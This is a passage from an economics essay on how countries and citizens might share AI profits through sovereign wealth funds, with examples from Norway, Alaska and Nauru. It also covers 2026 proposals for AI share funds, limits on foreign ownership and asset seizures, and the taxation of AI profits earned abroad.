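Workers would need large shareholdings to make up for lost wages. Suppose that AI sellers raise their annual payouts to shareholders from $2 to $6 for each $100 of shares at today's prices. A worker who loses $10,000 a year in wages would need $250,000 of these shares to make up for it. If every American share paid out this much more, which is a far too generous assumption, the holdings in the table would bring in an extra $5,900 a year for the average Norwegian, about $270 for the average German, and $1 for the average African.

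## Governments that own AI shares

Most workers could never buy enough AI shares to replace their wages, but a government can hold shares for everyone, including people with no savings. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that does this. Texas created the first in the mid-19th century to pay for its schools, according to Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, and Kuwait and Kiribati followed in the 1950s with money from oil and phosphate. About 100 large funds now hold more than $15 trillion.

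### From oil to income

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is the largest sovereign wealth fund. The Norwegian state pays into the fund when it earns more from oil and gas than it uses in its budget, and withdraws money when it earns less. Norway's central bank invests all of the fund abroad, so a slump at home doesn't also lower the fund's value. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026), the state has paid in 6,285 billion kroner since 1996 and withdrawn 687 billion. The fund's investments have earned 15,210 billion, two-thirds of its value of 22,683 billion (about $2.3 trillion) in June 2026.

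Norway's government may spend about 3% of its sovereign wealth fund in an average year, which is the return it expects after inflation. The money goes into the state budget, so Norwegians receive it as public services and lower taxes rather than as individual payments.

The fund made a record $184 billion in the first half of 2026, mainly on shares, according to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026). That is about $33,000 for each Norwegian. Under the 3% spending rule, it lets the government spend roughly $1,000 more per person every year for as long as the gain lasts. However, a stronger krone cancelled about a quarter of the gain in Norwegian money, and the fund lost 0.5% in the third quarter, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026).

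Alaska pays people directly. Its constitution sends at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which held $91 billion in July 2026. Each year the state may draw 5% of the fund's average value over five recent years. Averaging reduces how much the draw falls in a crash. If a fund that had been steady at 100 falls to 60 in a year, 5% of its current value drops from 5 to 3, while 5% of the five-year average drops only to 4.6.

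The legislature divides the draw between the state budget and an equal dividend for everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year, including children. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000 for each of some 600,000 recipients, which used less than a fifth of the draw. Patrick Schena, who studies sovereign funds, writes in Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) that the fund is now fully part of Alaska's revenue system. Alaskans still receive the fund's income, but a growing share of it pays for roads and schools rather than dividends, and the split is open to debate every year.

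Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, shows how such a fund can fail. It put royalties from its phosphate mines into a trust, which by common estimates held more than A$1 billion in the early 1990s, over A$100,000 for each resident. A decade later it held less than A$150 million. The trust had put much of its money into hotels and office buildings abroad and some bad ventures, including a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. Governments ran deficits, borrowed against the trust's property and could not repay, and in 2004 lenders took over its best-known building, a Melbourne office tower. By then most of the phosphate was gone too. Nauru had the same kind of windfall as Norway but no effective spending limit and little public accounting. A country that received AI shares would face the same temptation to borrow against them.

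### What the funds already own

Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. In mid-2026 it held 1.28% of Nvidia ($62 billion), 1.24% of Apple ($52 billion), 1.17% of Alphabet ($50 billion), 1.27% of Microsoft ($35 billion) and 1.7% of TSMC. The four American stakes are worth about $35,000 per Norwegian. Norwegians are less than 0.1% of the world's population, so their share of any rise in Nvidia's value is nearly 20 times their share of the population. Technology companies make up 32.2% of the fund's shares, or about 5,270 billion kroner, and returned 25.3% in the first half of the year.

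Almost all of this is in listed companies. The fund invests in listed shares, bonds, property and renewable energy, so it could not join the private funding rounds of the companies that develop AI models. Funds in the Gulf and Singapore have no such limit. GIC, one of Singapore's two state investors, co-led a $30 billion funding round at Anthropic in February 2026. Temasek, the other, also took part, along with Qatar's sovereign fund and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that also owns OpenAI shares. Through these funds, the Gulf and Singapore have bought the kind of unlisted stakes that Chen argues ordinary households cannot buy.

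Their total AI holdings are much harder to establish. Norway publishes every holding, while GIC does not publish its size. The funds also differ in who benefits from them. Only about one in ten people living in the United Arab Emirates or Qatar is a citizen, and the migrants who make up the rest have no claim on the state's wealth. If AI reduces the wages that these migrants send home to South Asia, the Gulf funds may well gain from the same use of AI, and the migrants would receive none of that gain.

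### How large a hedge would have to be

Countries that have no fund yet can work out how many AI shares would protect them. Suppose that AI could take over some of what a country exports, and that the country would then lose 3% of its output every year for good. At a discount rate of 5%, that loss is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60% of a year's output. If AI shares triple in the same event, every 1 invested gains 2, so the country needs to hold shares worth 30% of its output beforehand. In general:

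holding = yearly loss / (discount rate × (multiple − 1))

where the multiple is the value of AI shares after the event divided by their value before. The answer is very sensitive to it.

| If AI shares rise to | Holding needed (% of yearly output) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times their value | 120 |
| 2 times | 60 |
| 3 times | 30 |
| 5 times | 15 |

The calculation also assumes that the loss stays the same size. If the economy grows by 2% a year and the loss grows with it, the loss is worth 3 / (0.05 − 0.02) = 100% of output, and the holding rises from 30% to 50%.

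A country can also size its fund with a payout rule. To replace 5% of output every year with a payout of 4%, it needs a fund worth 5 / 0.04 = 125% of its output. A 4% payout is close to the most a fund can sustain. Norway's fund has earned 4.3% a year after inflation and costs since 1998, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. The fund only has to reach 125% after the boom, so if it is entirely in AI shares and they triple, it can start at 42% of output. If the fund's ordinary income already pays for pensions and schools, only the increase is available, and the fund has to start at 62.5%.

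Few funds would hold only AI shares. Technology companies account for about 23% of Norway's fund once its bonds and property are included. A country with the same mix would need a fund worth 130% of its yearly output to hold technology shares worth 30% of output. Norway's fund is worth more than four times its yearly output. Its technology shares are worth roughly a year's output, so if they tripled, the gain would offset a permanent loss of about 10% of output a year. Norway is probably the best-hedged country in the world against AI, because of its oil and a decision in the 1990s that was unrelated to AI. The same shares leave it badly exposed to a fall in the American market.

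### Buying at today's price

A government that buys AI shares now pays a price already raised by investors' expectation that AI will succeed. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that AI transforms the economy, making a share worth 300, and an 80% chance that it disappoints, making a share worth 50. Ignoring risk, they pay 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 50 = 100. A country that puts 30% of its output into these shares gains 60% of output if AI transforms the economy and loses 15% if it disappoints. At these odds, its average gain is zero (0.2 × 60 = 0.8 × 15).

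The fund is still useful as insurance because the country gets money if AI makes it poorer and gives some up if it doesn't. But governments shouldn't present the fund to voters as a way to get rich. If AI disappoints and the fund loses 15% of national output, the finance minister will have trouble explaining that the loss was the insurance premium.

Insurance can cost more than its average payout. If many investors want protection against the same event, they might bid the share price up to 120. The share then rises to only 2.5 times its price in the good case, so the country has to hold shares worth 40% of output, and it loses 23% of output when AI disappoints. If investors become certain that AI will transform the economy, the price reaches 300, and buying the share after that provides no protection. Korinek and Stiglitz make the same point about workers who try to insure themselves too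 late.

The shares may also fail to rise when the loss comes. If fierce competition drives AI prices down, a call-centre company in Manila can lose all its customers while the AI sellers earn little. AI shares protect a country well only if a few sellers keep the gains, as in Wossnig's simulation.

Most countries couldn't afford such a hedge. Africa's yearly output is close to $3 trillion, and 30% of that is almost $900 billion. Africans held $38 billion of American shares in 2025. A government that borrowed in dollars at 9% to buy a 30% holding would pay 2.7% of output a year in interest, nearly as much as the loss it was trying to insure against. It could move some of its central bank's foreign reserves from bonds into shares, but it keeps those reserves for emergencies, and a stock market crash could halve the value of the shares just when it needed the money. Saving 1% of output a year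 at a return 4 points above economic growth would build a 30% holding after 20 years, by which time it may be settled who gained from AI.

Countries without savings therefore have to get shares through gifts, bargaining or taxes that companies pay in shares. The 2026 proposals include all three methods, but they come mostly from the country that least needs the hedge.

### Four plans from 2026

Senator Sanders, an independent from Vermont, made the largest proposal in June 2026. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, paid in their own shares. The tax would apply to companies whose annual sales of data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics total at least $200 million. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off within 90 days, so that the fund owns only the AI part. Companies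 that move abroad would still owe the tax if Americans still manage them or most of their shareholders stay the same.

A commission of seven would run the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. One member would represent labour and another would bring expertise in AI safety. The commission would vote the fund's shares, and the fund would pay out 5% of its value every year as cheques and public spending on things like health care and housing. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which would make the annual payout $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million residents.

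In a June survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans supported requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock. But Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

The Trump administration has been buying stakes in companies instead of legislating. By December 2026 the federal government owned stakes in 41 companies, from small mining firms to the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. That summer, Fortune had put the whole programme at $27 billion, about $80 per resident. Trump has also talked about stakes in AI companies. In June he told reporters that he wanted Americans to be partners "in this revolution", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), which described the stakes under discussion as voluntary. He has lately mused about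 a stake in Nvidia. A 9.9% stake, the size the government took in Intel, would have been worth about $480 billion in mid-2026.

In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" as part of a set of policy ideas it calls "intentionally early and exploratory." Companies and policymakers would work out together how to finance the fund. According to the passage that Futurism quotes, it would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in the many other companies that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens.

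Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* describes reports in July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed giving the American government 5% of the company, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Executives suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta could do the same, though there was no sign that any of them had agreed. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $125 per American, and a 4% annual payout would give each person $5 a year. At mid-2026 prices, 5% of Alphabet would have been worth five times as much as the OpenAI stake. The plan may already have been abandoned, since Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) mentions a later report that Altman had rejected it in private.

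In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain, which hosts AI but doesn't own much of it. The fund would take a share of the profits whenever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company. Britain has about 500 data centres, and another 315 projects have applied for connections to the electricity grid. Byrne notes that Microsoft has been offered connections dated 2033. A government that can shorten that wait has something valuable to offer in return for a share of the profits. Byrne also hopes that a dividend would make the public friendlier to AI. In a May poll he cites, 65% of Britons expected the benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected everyone to share fairly in them.

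Byrne's plan is the most useful model of the four for a country without savings, because the state gets its stake in exchange for permits, land and power. In the earlier example, a foreign company's data centre added 12 to a region's output but only 2 to its residents' income. If the region had taken a tenth of the data centre's profit in return for the site and the grid connection, residents would have received 3. This modest gain depends on the company having no equally good site elsewhere. A stake in the data centre is also worth less than a stake in the parent company, which can charge the data centre high fees for chips and software so that the profit appears in another country.

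### Who counts as the public

| Plan | How the state gets shares | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Compulsory tax, paid in shares | "Everyone in America" |
| Trump administration | Deals with individual companies | The federal government, and so its taxpayers |
| OpenAI | Undecided; companies and government to agree | "Every citizen" |
| Byrne | In return for public assets and support | The British public |

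A fund for citizens would leave out the more than 20 million people who live in the United States but are not citizens, even if AI took their jobs. Alaska's rule, which requires a year of residence, would include many of them.

All four plans would share AI gains only within one country. This is awkward for Sanders because the case for his bill rests partly on the claim that AI came from "the collective knowledge of humanity", and most of humanity lives outside the United States. By that argument, a Kenyan novelist whose books helped train a model has as good a claim to a share as an American novelist. Sanders could reply that Congress answers to American voters and that other countries can tax AI companies too, but few of them have AI companies of this size. OpenAI's paper focuses on the United States but acknowledges that solutions "must ultimately be global", as The Decoder reported.

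Sanders's plan would move money from foreigners to Americans, because its tax would take half of every company, including half of what foreign shareholders own. If foreigners hold 18% of these companies, as they do of American shares in general, about $1.3 trillion of the fund's $7 trillion would come from them. Norway would lose about $31 billion on its Nvidia shares alone, and Canadian and Dutch pension savers would also lose money. The plan would spread AI wealth more widely within the United States, but it would partly reverse the gains other countries have made through share ownership, which has so far been the largest channel for AI gains to cross borders.

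### Cash, votes and valuations

Cameron objects that Sanders's fund could not both control the companies and pay people. Technology companies reinvest their profits and pay tiny dividends, so a 5% payout would be about ten times the dividends on their shares. The fund would have to sell shares every year to make up the difference, losing votes with each sale. If dividends covered 0.5% and the fund sold 4.5% of its shares a year, its stake would fall from 50% to 32% in ten years and 20% in twenty.

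This conflict is real, but it would develop more slowly than Cameron implies. The fund would have a dominant vote for at least a decade, and if share prices rose by more than 4.5% a year, its smaller stake would be worth more than the original one. Companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, and a fund that sells to them in proportion to its stake keeps its percentage. Norway avoids the problem in part because new oil money still flows into its fund. In 2025 the fund received about 2% of its value in dividends, interest and rent, less than the government may spend.

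Cameron also objects that the fund would never be worth $7 trillion, because investors would mark down companies that the government had half seized and openly intended to slow down. A 30% markdown would cut the yearly payment from $1,000 per person to about $720, which would still be a success because the fund paid nothing for the shares. The tax is more likely to do harm through its effect on companies that don't exist yet. A surprise tax on shares that people already own can't change what they did to earn them. But this tax would also fall on every new company that reaches $200 million in AI sales, so the owners of a company with $199 million would lose half of it by selling $1 million more. Some owners would stop growing their companies, split them up or start them in another country. A rate that rose gradually would reduce this problem but raise less money.

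Senator Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that if AI companies fell in value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true in the narrow sense that the government would have borrowed nothing, but the fund's payments would still shrink with the share price. If the payments were funding health care and AI shares lost half their value, Congress would have to find $175 billion a year elsewhere or cut the care.

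Futurism similarly complains that OpenAI's idea ties people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. OpenAI's fund would limit this risk in the standard way, by owning many kinds of companies, as Norway's fund does. Even so, the ten largest holdings in Norway's fund make up about 20% of all its shares, according to Oninvest. A more diversified fund is safer in an AI crash but pays less if AI takes people's jobs. Which risk matters more depends on how much the country's economy already depends on AI. The US economy largely does, and an AI crash would hurt its tax revenue and pensions anyway, so a fund full of AI shares would add to a risk Americans already carry. The same shares would reduce risk for Kenya, whose economy depends less on AI.

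Borrowing makes concentration more dangerous. Zuckerman reports that economists on the left and right warn that the United States would have to pay for a fund with debt because it runs a budget deficit. The Fulcrum recommends borrowing because a one-time gift of 5% runs out. Under its proposal, the Treasury would sell ten-year notes and invest the proceeds for a decade. If the Treasury borrows $100 at 4.5%, it owes about $155 after ten years. If the investments earn 7% a year, they are worth $197 and the public gains $42. If they earn nothing, the public loses $55. This arrangement is a bet with borrowed money rather than a way to share gains from AI. Any country with good credit can make the same bet, and doing so has little to do with owning the companies that win.

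### When the owner also writes the rules

The Intel deal is the best evidence so far of what happens when a government wants shares in a company that depends on it. Intel was due to receive federal grants for chip factories, and in August 2025 the government took 9.9% of the company in return for paying them. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that court documents made public in 2026 suggest the board felt it had no choice. A government lawyer had warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". In its papers, the board also considered what the administration could do for the company, "including with customers". The documents come from a lawsuit by shareholders, who benefit from showing that the board gave in, and Intel's full meeting notes remain sealed. Even so, both the threat and the promise relied on powers that an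 ordinary investor doesn't have.

A state that owns a stake in a company may also regulate it less strictly. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies like the idea of a public fund because it would protect them from regulation and from Chinese competitors. The US government already earns money from a decision that should be based on security. According to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, it allows Nvidia and AMD to sell chips to China in exchange for part of the revenue.

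Owning 9.9% of Intel gives the American federal government a reason to favour it over other chipmakers. Defenders can answer that governments already have a stake in every company through taxes on profits, but the 21% federal tax gives no such reason because Intel's rivals pay it too. By that logic, a fund that owns the same share of every AI company, as Sanders's would, is less likely to distort competition than a set of separate deals, though it would have more to gain from weak regulation of the whole industry. Sanders's commission would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, and his bill does not specify what the commission should do when a safer product earns less.

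The conflict is sharper for people outside the country. Korinek and Stiglitz already doubted that an AI company's home government would protect foreign customers from high prices. If the government owned half of the company and paid its citizens from the profits, overcharging a hospital in Nairobi would increase the payments to people in Ohio, and an antitrust case would reduce them.

Norway has none of these problems. It owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies that it doesn't regulate. Its fund voted at 6,899 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2026, but a holder of 1.5% cannot control a company. Any country without large AI companies could do the same if it had the money. The United States and China can't, because the AI companies they would want to own are mostly domestic. Their closest option is a fund that holds non-voting shares, under managers whom the regulators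 cannot instruct. Such a fund would give up the control that Sanders wants and leave safety to ordinary law.

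## Limits on foreign ownership and seized assets

Norway can share in the AI boom through its sovereign wealth fund only while other countries let the fund buy shares, collect the income and sell. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Norwegian government told the fund to sell its Russian shares, which had been worth about 27 billion kroner at the start of the year. The next day Russia barred foreigners from selling, and the fund soon wrote off almost all of the shares' value. The loss was about 0.2% of the fund, whose American shares make up a far larger part.

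### How foreign shareholders lose out

Some countries cap what foreigners may own. A 2024 American law required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States, and treated a 20% Chinese stake as control. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the American app into a joint venture and kept 19.9%. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX took 15% each, so part of the ownership moved from a Chinese company to a Gulf investor.

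A country can also tax foreign holders more heavily. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill whose Section 899 would have raised taxes on investors from countries with taxes the US considered unfair, such as levies on digital services. The rate would have risen by 5 percentage points a year, so a French saver who paid 15% on American dividends would have paid 35% after four years. Congress dropped the section in late June, after the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the global minimum tax. Section 899 would have taken little of foreign investors' gains from AI, because those gains have come mostly from higher share prices rather than dividends. If a technology company pays out 0.5% of its value in dividends each year, an extra 20 points of tax costs the holder 0.1% of the shares' value a year.

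Capital controls let foreigners keep their shares but stop them from taking the money home. During the Asian financial crisis, on 1 September 1998, Malaysia ordered foreign investors to keep the proceeds of share sales in the country for 12 months. In February 1999 it replaced the ban with a levy on withdrawals, and most investors eventually got their money out. A year's delay is a nuisance for an ordinary investor, but a government that had bought AI shares to pay for unemployment benefits could not wait that long.

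In February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia still owns the money but cannot use it. Most of it is held in the European Union, mainly in Belgium, and the EU has passed much of the profit on it to Ukraine since 2024. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite, but its leaders shelved a plan to lend Ukraine the money itself, partly because Belgium feared legal claims.

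Oil-producing states expropriated companies, taking ownership of them, throughout the 1970s. Venezuela took over its foreign oil companies on 1 January 1976 and paid about $1 billion, based on the book value of their equipment, which left out most of what the oil was worth. The price of oil had roughly quadrupled two years earlier, so the owners lost their claim soon after it became much more valuable. Investors have since gained stronger legal rights, but these are hard to enforce. In 2019 an international tribunal awarded the American company ConocoPhillips more than $8 billion for projects that Venezuela had seized in 2007, but by 2025 the company had collected little of it.

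Controlling owners can do similar damage without the state. Suppose a company is worth 100 and has 100 shares, of which foreigners hold 20. The controlling owner has the company sell 100 new shares to a friendly firm for 0.10 each. The company is now worth 110 and has 200 shares, so the value of the foreigners' shares falls from 20 to 11. In 1999, subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Yukos approved huge share issues to obscure offshore companies, and Kenneth Dart, the largest outside investor, sold his holdings at the end of the year.

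These risks make AI shares a more expensive hedge. In the earlier example, a country that stood to lose 60% of a year's output needed AI shares worth 30% of output, provided they tripled. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the host country seizes the shares once they have tripled. The average gain per unit invested falls from 2 to 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4, so the country needs shares worth 60 / 1.4 = 43% of output. Even these cover the loss only on average. If the host country seizes them, the investing country loses the 43% it invested as well as the 60%. Investors normally reduce this risk by spreading shares over many host countries, but most AI companies are in two countries.

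### Foreign stakes in American AI companies

People in most countries can buy a few Nvidia shares on an exchange without US government approval. Stakes that are larger or involve closer ties to the company go through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that can clear a deal, attach conditions to it or recommend that the president block it.

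CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreigner control, which doesn't require a majority. A sovereign wealth fund with 30% of the votes and two board seats almost certainly has control, according to Compute Law Blog, which quotes the federal definition. Since a 2018 law, CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, nonpublic technical information, or a say in important decisions. Most developers of AI models probably fall into one of these groups. An investor that is at least 49% owned by a foreign government must notify CFIUS before buying 25% or more of the votes in such a company.

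US limits on foreign investment depend heavily on the investor's country. A February 2025 memorandum by President Trump called for tighter limits on Chinese investment and a fast track for allies. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the fast track covers sovereign wealth funds, on condition that the investors avoid partnering with American adversaries. Under a planned "Known Investor Program", allied investors could file much of their information before they have a deal. CFIUS asked for public comments on the program in February 2026, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026).

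Gulf investors met this condition before it became official policy. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, sold its Chinese holdings before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. In return for access to American chips and companies, the Emirates move capital to the United States and give up some business with China.

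### Foreign stakes in Chinese AI companies

In April 2026, China blocked Meta's takeover of Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research. It was the first publicly reported case of China blocking a foreign takeover of an AI company. Chinese founders started Butterfly Effect in 2022 and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. By the end of that year it had annual revenue of about $100 million, growing by 20% a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Meta bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

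China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus on 27 April and ordered the parties to withdraw. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* reports that the agency's one-line statement did not name Meta. In June, early investors including the Chinese internet company Tencent planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that Manus was independent again under its founders by September.

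The commission acted under security review rules that took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that foreigners must file before they take control of a company in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or internet services. As in the United States, a minority shareholder can have control, for example if it has enough votes to sway the board or has influence over the company's technology. A review can last 105 working days or longer. The rules also cover shares that foreigners buy on a stock exchange if the purchase affects national security.

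Zhou infers that the commission was worried about the export of technology, data and skilled staff, and that it treated Manus as Chinese despite the move to Singapore. The commission gave no reasons, but its order shows that a foreign address did not protect the deal. The decision also keeps risk in China. When founders sell to a foreign company, they exchange an uncertain claim on AI profits for cash, and the buyer's shareholders take on the uncertainty. Manus's founders and early investors now bear that uncertainty again.

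Small foreign investors can still buy shares in Chinese AI developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Shares in Alibaba or Tencent give foreigners a weaker claim because Chinese law limits foreign ownership of internet businesses. Foreigners instead own part of a Cayman Islands company that has contracts with the Chinese businesses. In 2011 Alibaba disclosed that it had moved its payment service, Alipay, to a company controlled by its founder, Jack Ma, who said Chinese licensing rules required this. The American company Yahoo, which owned about 43% of Alibaba, said it had learned of the transfer only afterwards. A settlement promised Alibaba a payment when Alipay went public, and Alibaba later swapped this for a third of Alipay's parent company.

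The United States also limits what Americans may own in China. Since January 2025, American investors have had to report some deals with Chinese chip and AI companies and stay out of others. The government received only about 100 reports in the first 21 months, according to *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (US Treasury, 2026). That document proposes new rules under a law that Congress passed in December 2025, and is open for comment until 7 December 2026. The draft would widen the ban on investing in AI systems and end the option of simply reporting such deals, according to *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026). It would also extend the rules to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The current rules exempt publicly traded shares, so they mainly restrict private stakes, where early gains from AI have been largest.

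### Profits without votes

A share combines a claim on profits with a vote, and companies can separate the two. Alphabet, Google's parent, sells one class of shares with no votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds well over half of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares. A foreign holder can therefore receive its full portion of the profits without influence over the company.

A foreign state has already invested in an AI developer without gaining a vote. In March 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold most of its Anthropic shares, which carried no voting rights. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala. Anthropic's value has since multiplied, and the shares gained as much as they would have with voting rights.

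Shareholders without votes are easier to cheat, however. If an owner with 13% of the profits diverts $100 from the company to a private business, the owner loses only $13 as a shareholder. Foreigners without votes rely on the host country's courts and on local shareholders who hold the same shares and would also complain. Alphabet's non-voting shares offer the protection of local shareholders because millions of Americans own them. A special class of shares for foreigners would lack that protection, and politicians could cut its payouts without hurting voters in their own country.

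### AI in rival blocs

Two 2026 studies examine what happens when geopolitical rivalry restricts the flow of capital and technology. In *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, Toledo and Montes-Rojas model an AI-advanced and an AI-lagging economy. Companies use ordinary capital, labour and AI capital such as data centres. Households can hold foreign bonds, but doing so costs them

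cost = ½ × κ × (foreign holdings)²

where κ rises with the political distance between the two countries. Lagging economies depend more on imported AI capital, and their companies can borrow only half the value of their ordinary capital, against three-quarters in the advanced economy. When barriers rise, AI capital becomes more expensive, companies invest less, and wages fall. A further version adds a "connector" that trades with both sides, with political distances based on Mexico's. The table shows the change in lifetime consumption when AI can replace workers fairly easily.

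| Tension between the blocs | AI-advanced | AI-lagging | Connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | −0.21% | −1.35% | +0.51% |
| Intermediate | −0.57% | −2.92% | +0.72% |
| Extreme | −1.86% | −6.48% | +0.08% |

The connector country gains because investment is rerouted through it, but it loses most of that advantage once the blocs hardly deal with each other. In the advanced economy, the poorest fifth of households lose 1.25% and the richest fifth lose 0.50%, because poor households live mainly on wages.

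The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Toledo and Montes-Rojas write that κ nearly quadruples between moderate and extreme tension, but their own formula and estimates give a rise of about 3%. In the results they list, the lagging economy loses 3.5 to 6.4 times as much as the leader, not the 4 to 8.8 times mentioned earlier. The model is also of little use for studying how AI profits are shared, because its households hold foreign bonds and not foreign shares.

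Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AI in a Fragmenting World*, study how AI spreads between countries, focusing on the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. They find that rivalry slows the spread by making trade more expensive, restricting technology and data, and reducing cross-border investment. Like Toledo and Montes-Rojas, they find that connector countries can gain, and that some could do even better than in a world without rival blocs. To gain in this way, a country needs links with all the main technology centres, lower barriers to trade in AI goods, and its own skills and infrastructure.

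Poor countries have more to fear from losing access to AI than from losing their American shares. Cerutti and colleagues estimate that limited access to chips, computing power and data would reduce output growth in emerging and low-income countries by about 1 percentage point. In their optimistic scenario without such limits, AI adds only 2.7% to the output of low-income countries over ten years. American shares held by Africans are worth a little over 1% of the continent's yearly output, and Africa would lose that amount once if the US government seized them all. Norway's American shares are worth about 1.7 times its yearly output, so ownership rules matter far more to Norwegians than to Africans.

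### Security and risk sharing

The security case for limits is strongest where an investor gains control or know-how. American officials argue that money from American investors often comes with advice and contacts that help Chinese companies succeed. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, warns that Chinese investors have repeatedly hidden behind layers of holding companies, venture funds and minority stakes. It wants the fast track for allies to require more disclosure of the real owners.

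These concerns don't justify keeping a Kenyan pension fund out of Alphabet's non-voting shares. Limits on board seats, technical information and large blocks of votes deal with most of the danger. They reduce risk sharing only a little, because investors can receive dividends and price gains without any of these. Bans on stakes in private companies reduce it more, since those companies may earn much of the profit from AI before they list. A ban can still be justified when the investor buys new shares, because the money finances a rival's AI. It is harder to defend for existing shares, because the money goes to the previous owner.

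It is harder to say whether rivals should own part of each other's AI industries. If Chinese shareholders profit from American AI, China has some reason to want it to succeed and something to lose in a conflict. But their American shares are insurance only if Washington would still honour them after a serious quarrel over AI, when China might need them most. The freeze of Russia's reserves makes that harder to believe. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each year from 2022 to 2024, and while they had other motives too, gold stored at home is safe from a foreign freeze. However, gold doesn't give a country a share of the gains when AI companies prosper.

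Countries outside both blocs face conflicting advice. The fragmentation studies suggest that they gain by dealing with everyone, while the American fast track rewards investors who stay away from China. A Gulf fund is free to choose because it has billions of dollars to offer. A poorer country that gave up Chinese technology to qualify would lose cheap AI and have little money to invest through the fast track. It would do better to keep its Chinese suppliers and buy listed American shares, which need no special approval.

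## Taxing AI profits earned in other countries

A country that cannot afford AI shares can still try to tax the companies that sell AI to its people. This is source taxation, which taxes profit where the customers or the activity are, whereas residence taxation taxes it where the company or its owners are based. The League of Nations drew up the first model treaties for dividing profits between countries in 1928 (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). At that time, a company that sold a lot in a foreign country usually needed an office, a warehouse or an agent there, but an AI company does not.

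### One subscription payment

Suppose a customer in Lisbon buys an AI subscription for €100 plus tax. The seller is the Irish subsidiary of an American developer, an arrangement that OpenAI and Anthropic both use in the EU. The tax rates below are real, but the costs and profits are invented.

1. Portugal collects 23% value-added tax (VAT), or €23, on top of the price. The customer pays it.
2. The Irish subsidiary receives the €100. It spends €20 on data centres and customer support and pays its American parent a €70 licence fee for the model. Ireland taxes the remaining €10 at 15% and collects €1.50.
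3. The American parent receives the €70 and spends €40 of it on research and other costs. The United States taxes much of the profit that American companies earn from foreign customers at about 14% instead of 21%, so it collects €4.20 on the remaining €30.
4. The shareholders own the €34.30 that is left. Their home countries may tax it when they receive dividends or sell their shares.

The companies made a profit of €40 from a customer in Portugal, and Portugal taxed none of it. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office, and a website doesn't count. If the developer opened a marketing office in Lisbon, it would normally pay the office its costs plus a small margin. An office that costs €2 for every €100 of sales might then report a profit of 20 cents, on which Portugal would collect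 about 4 cents.

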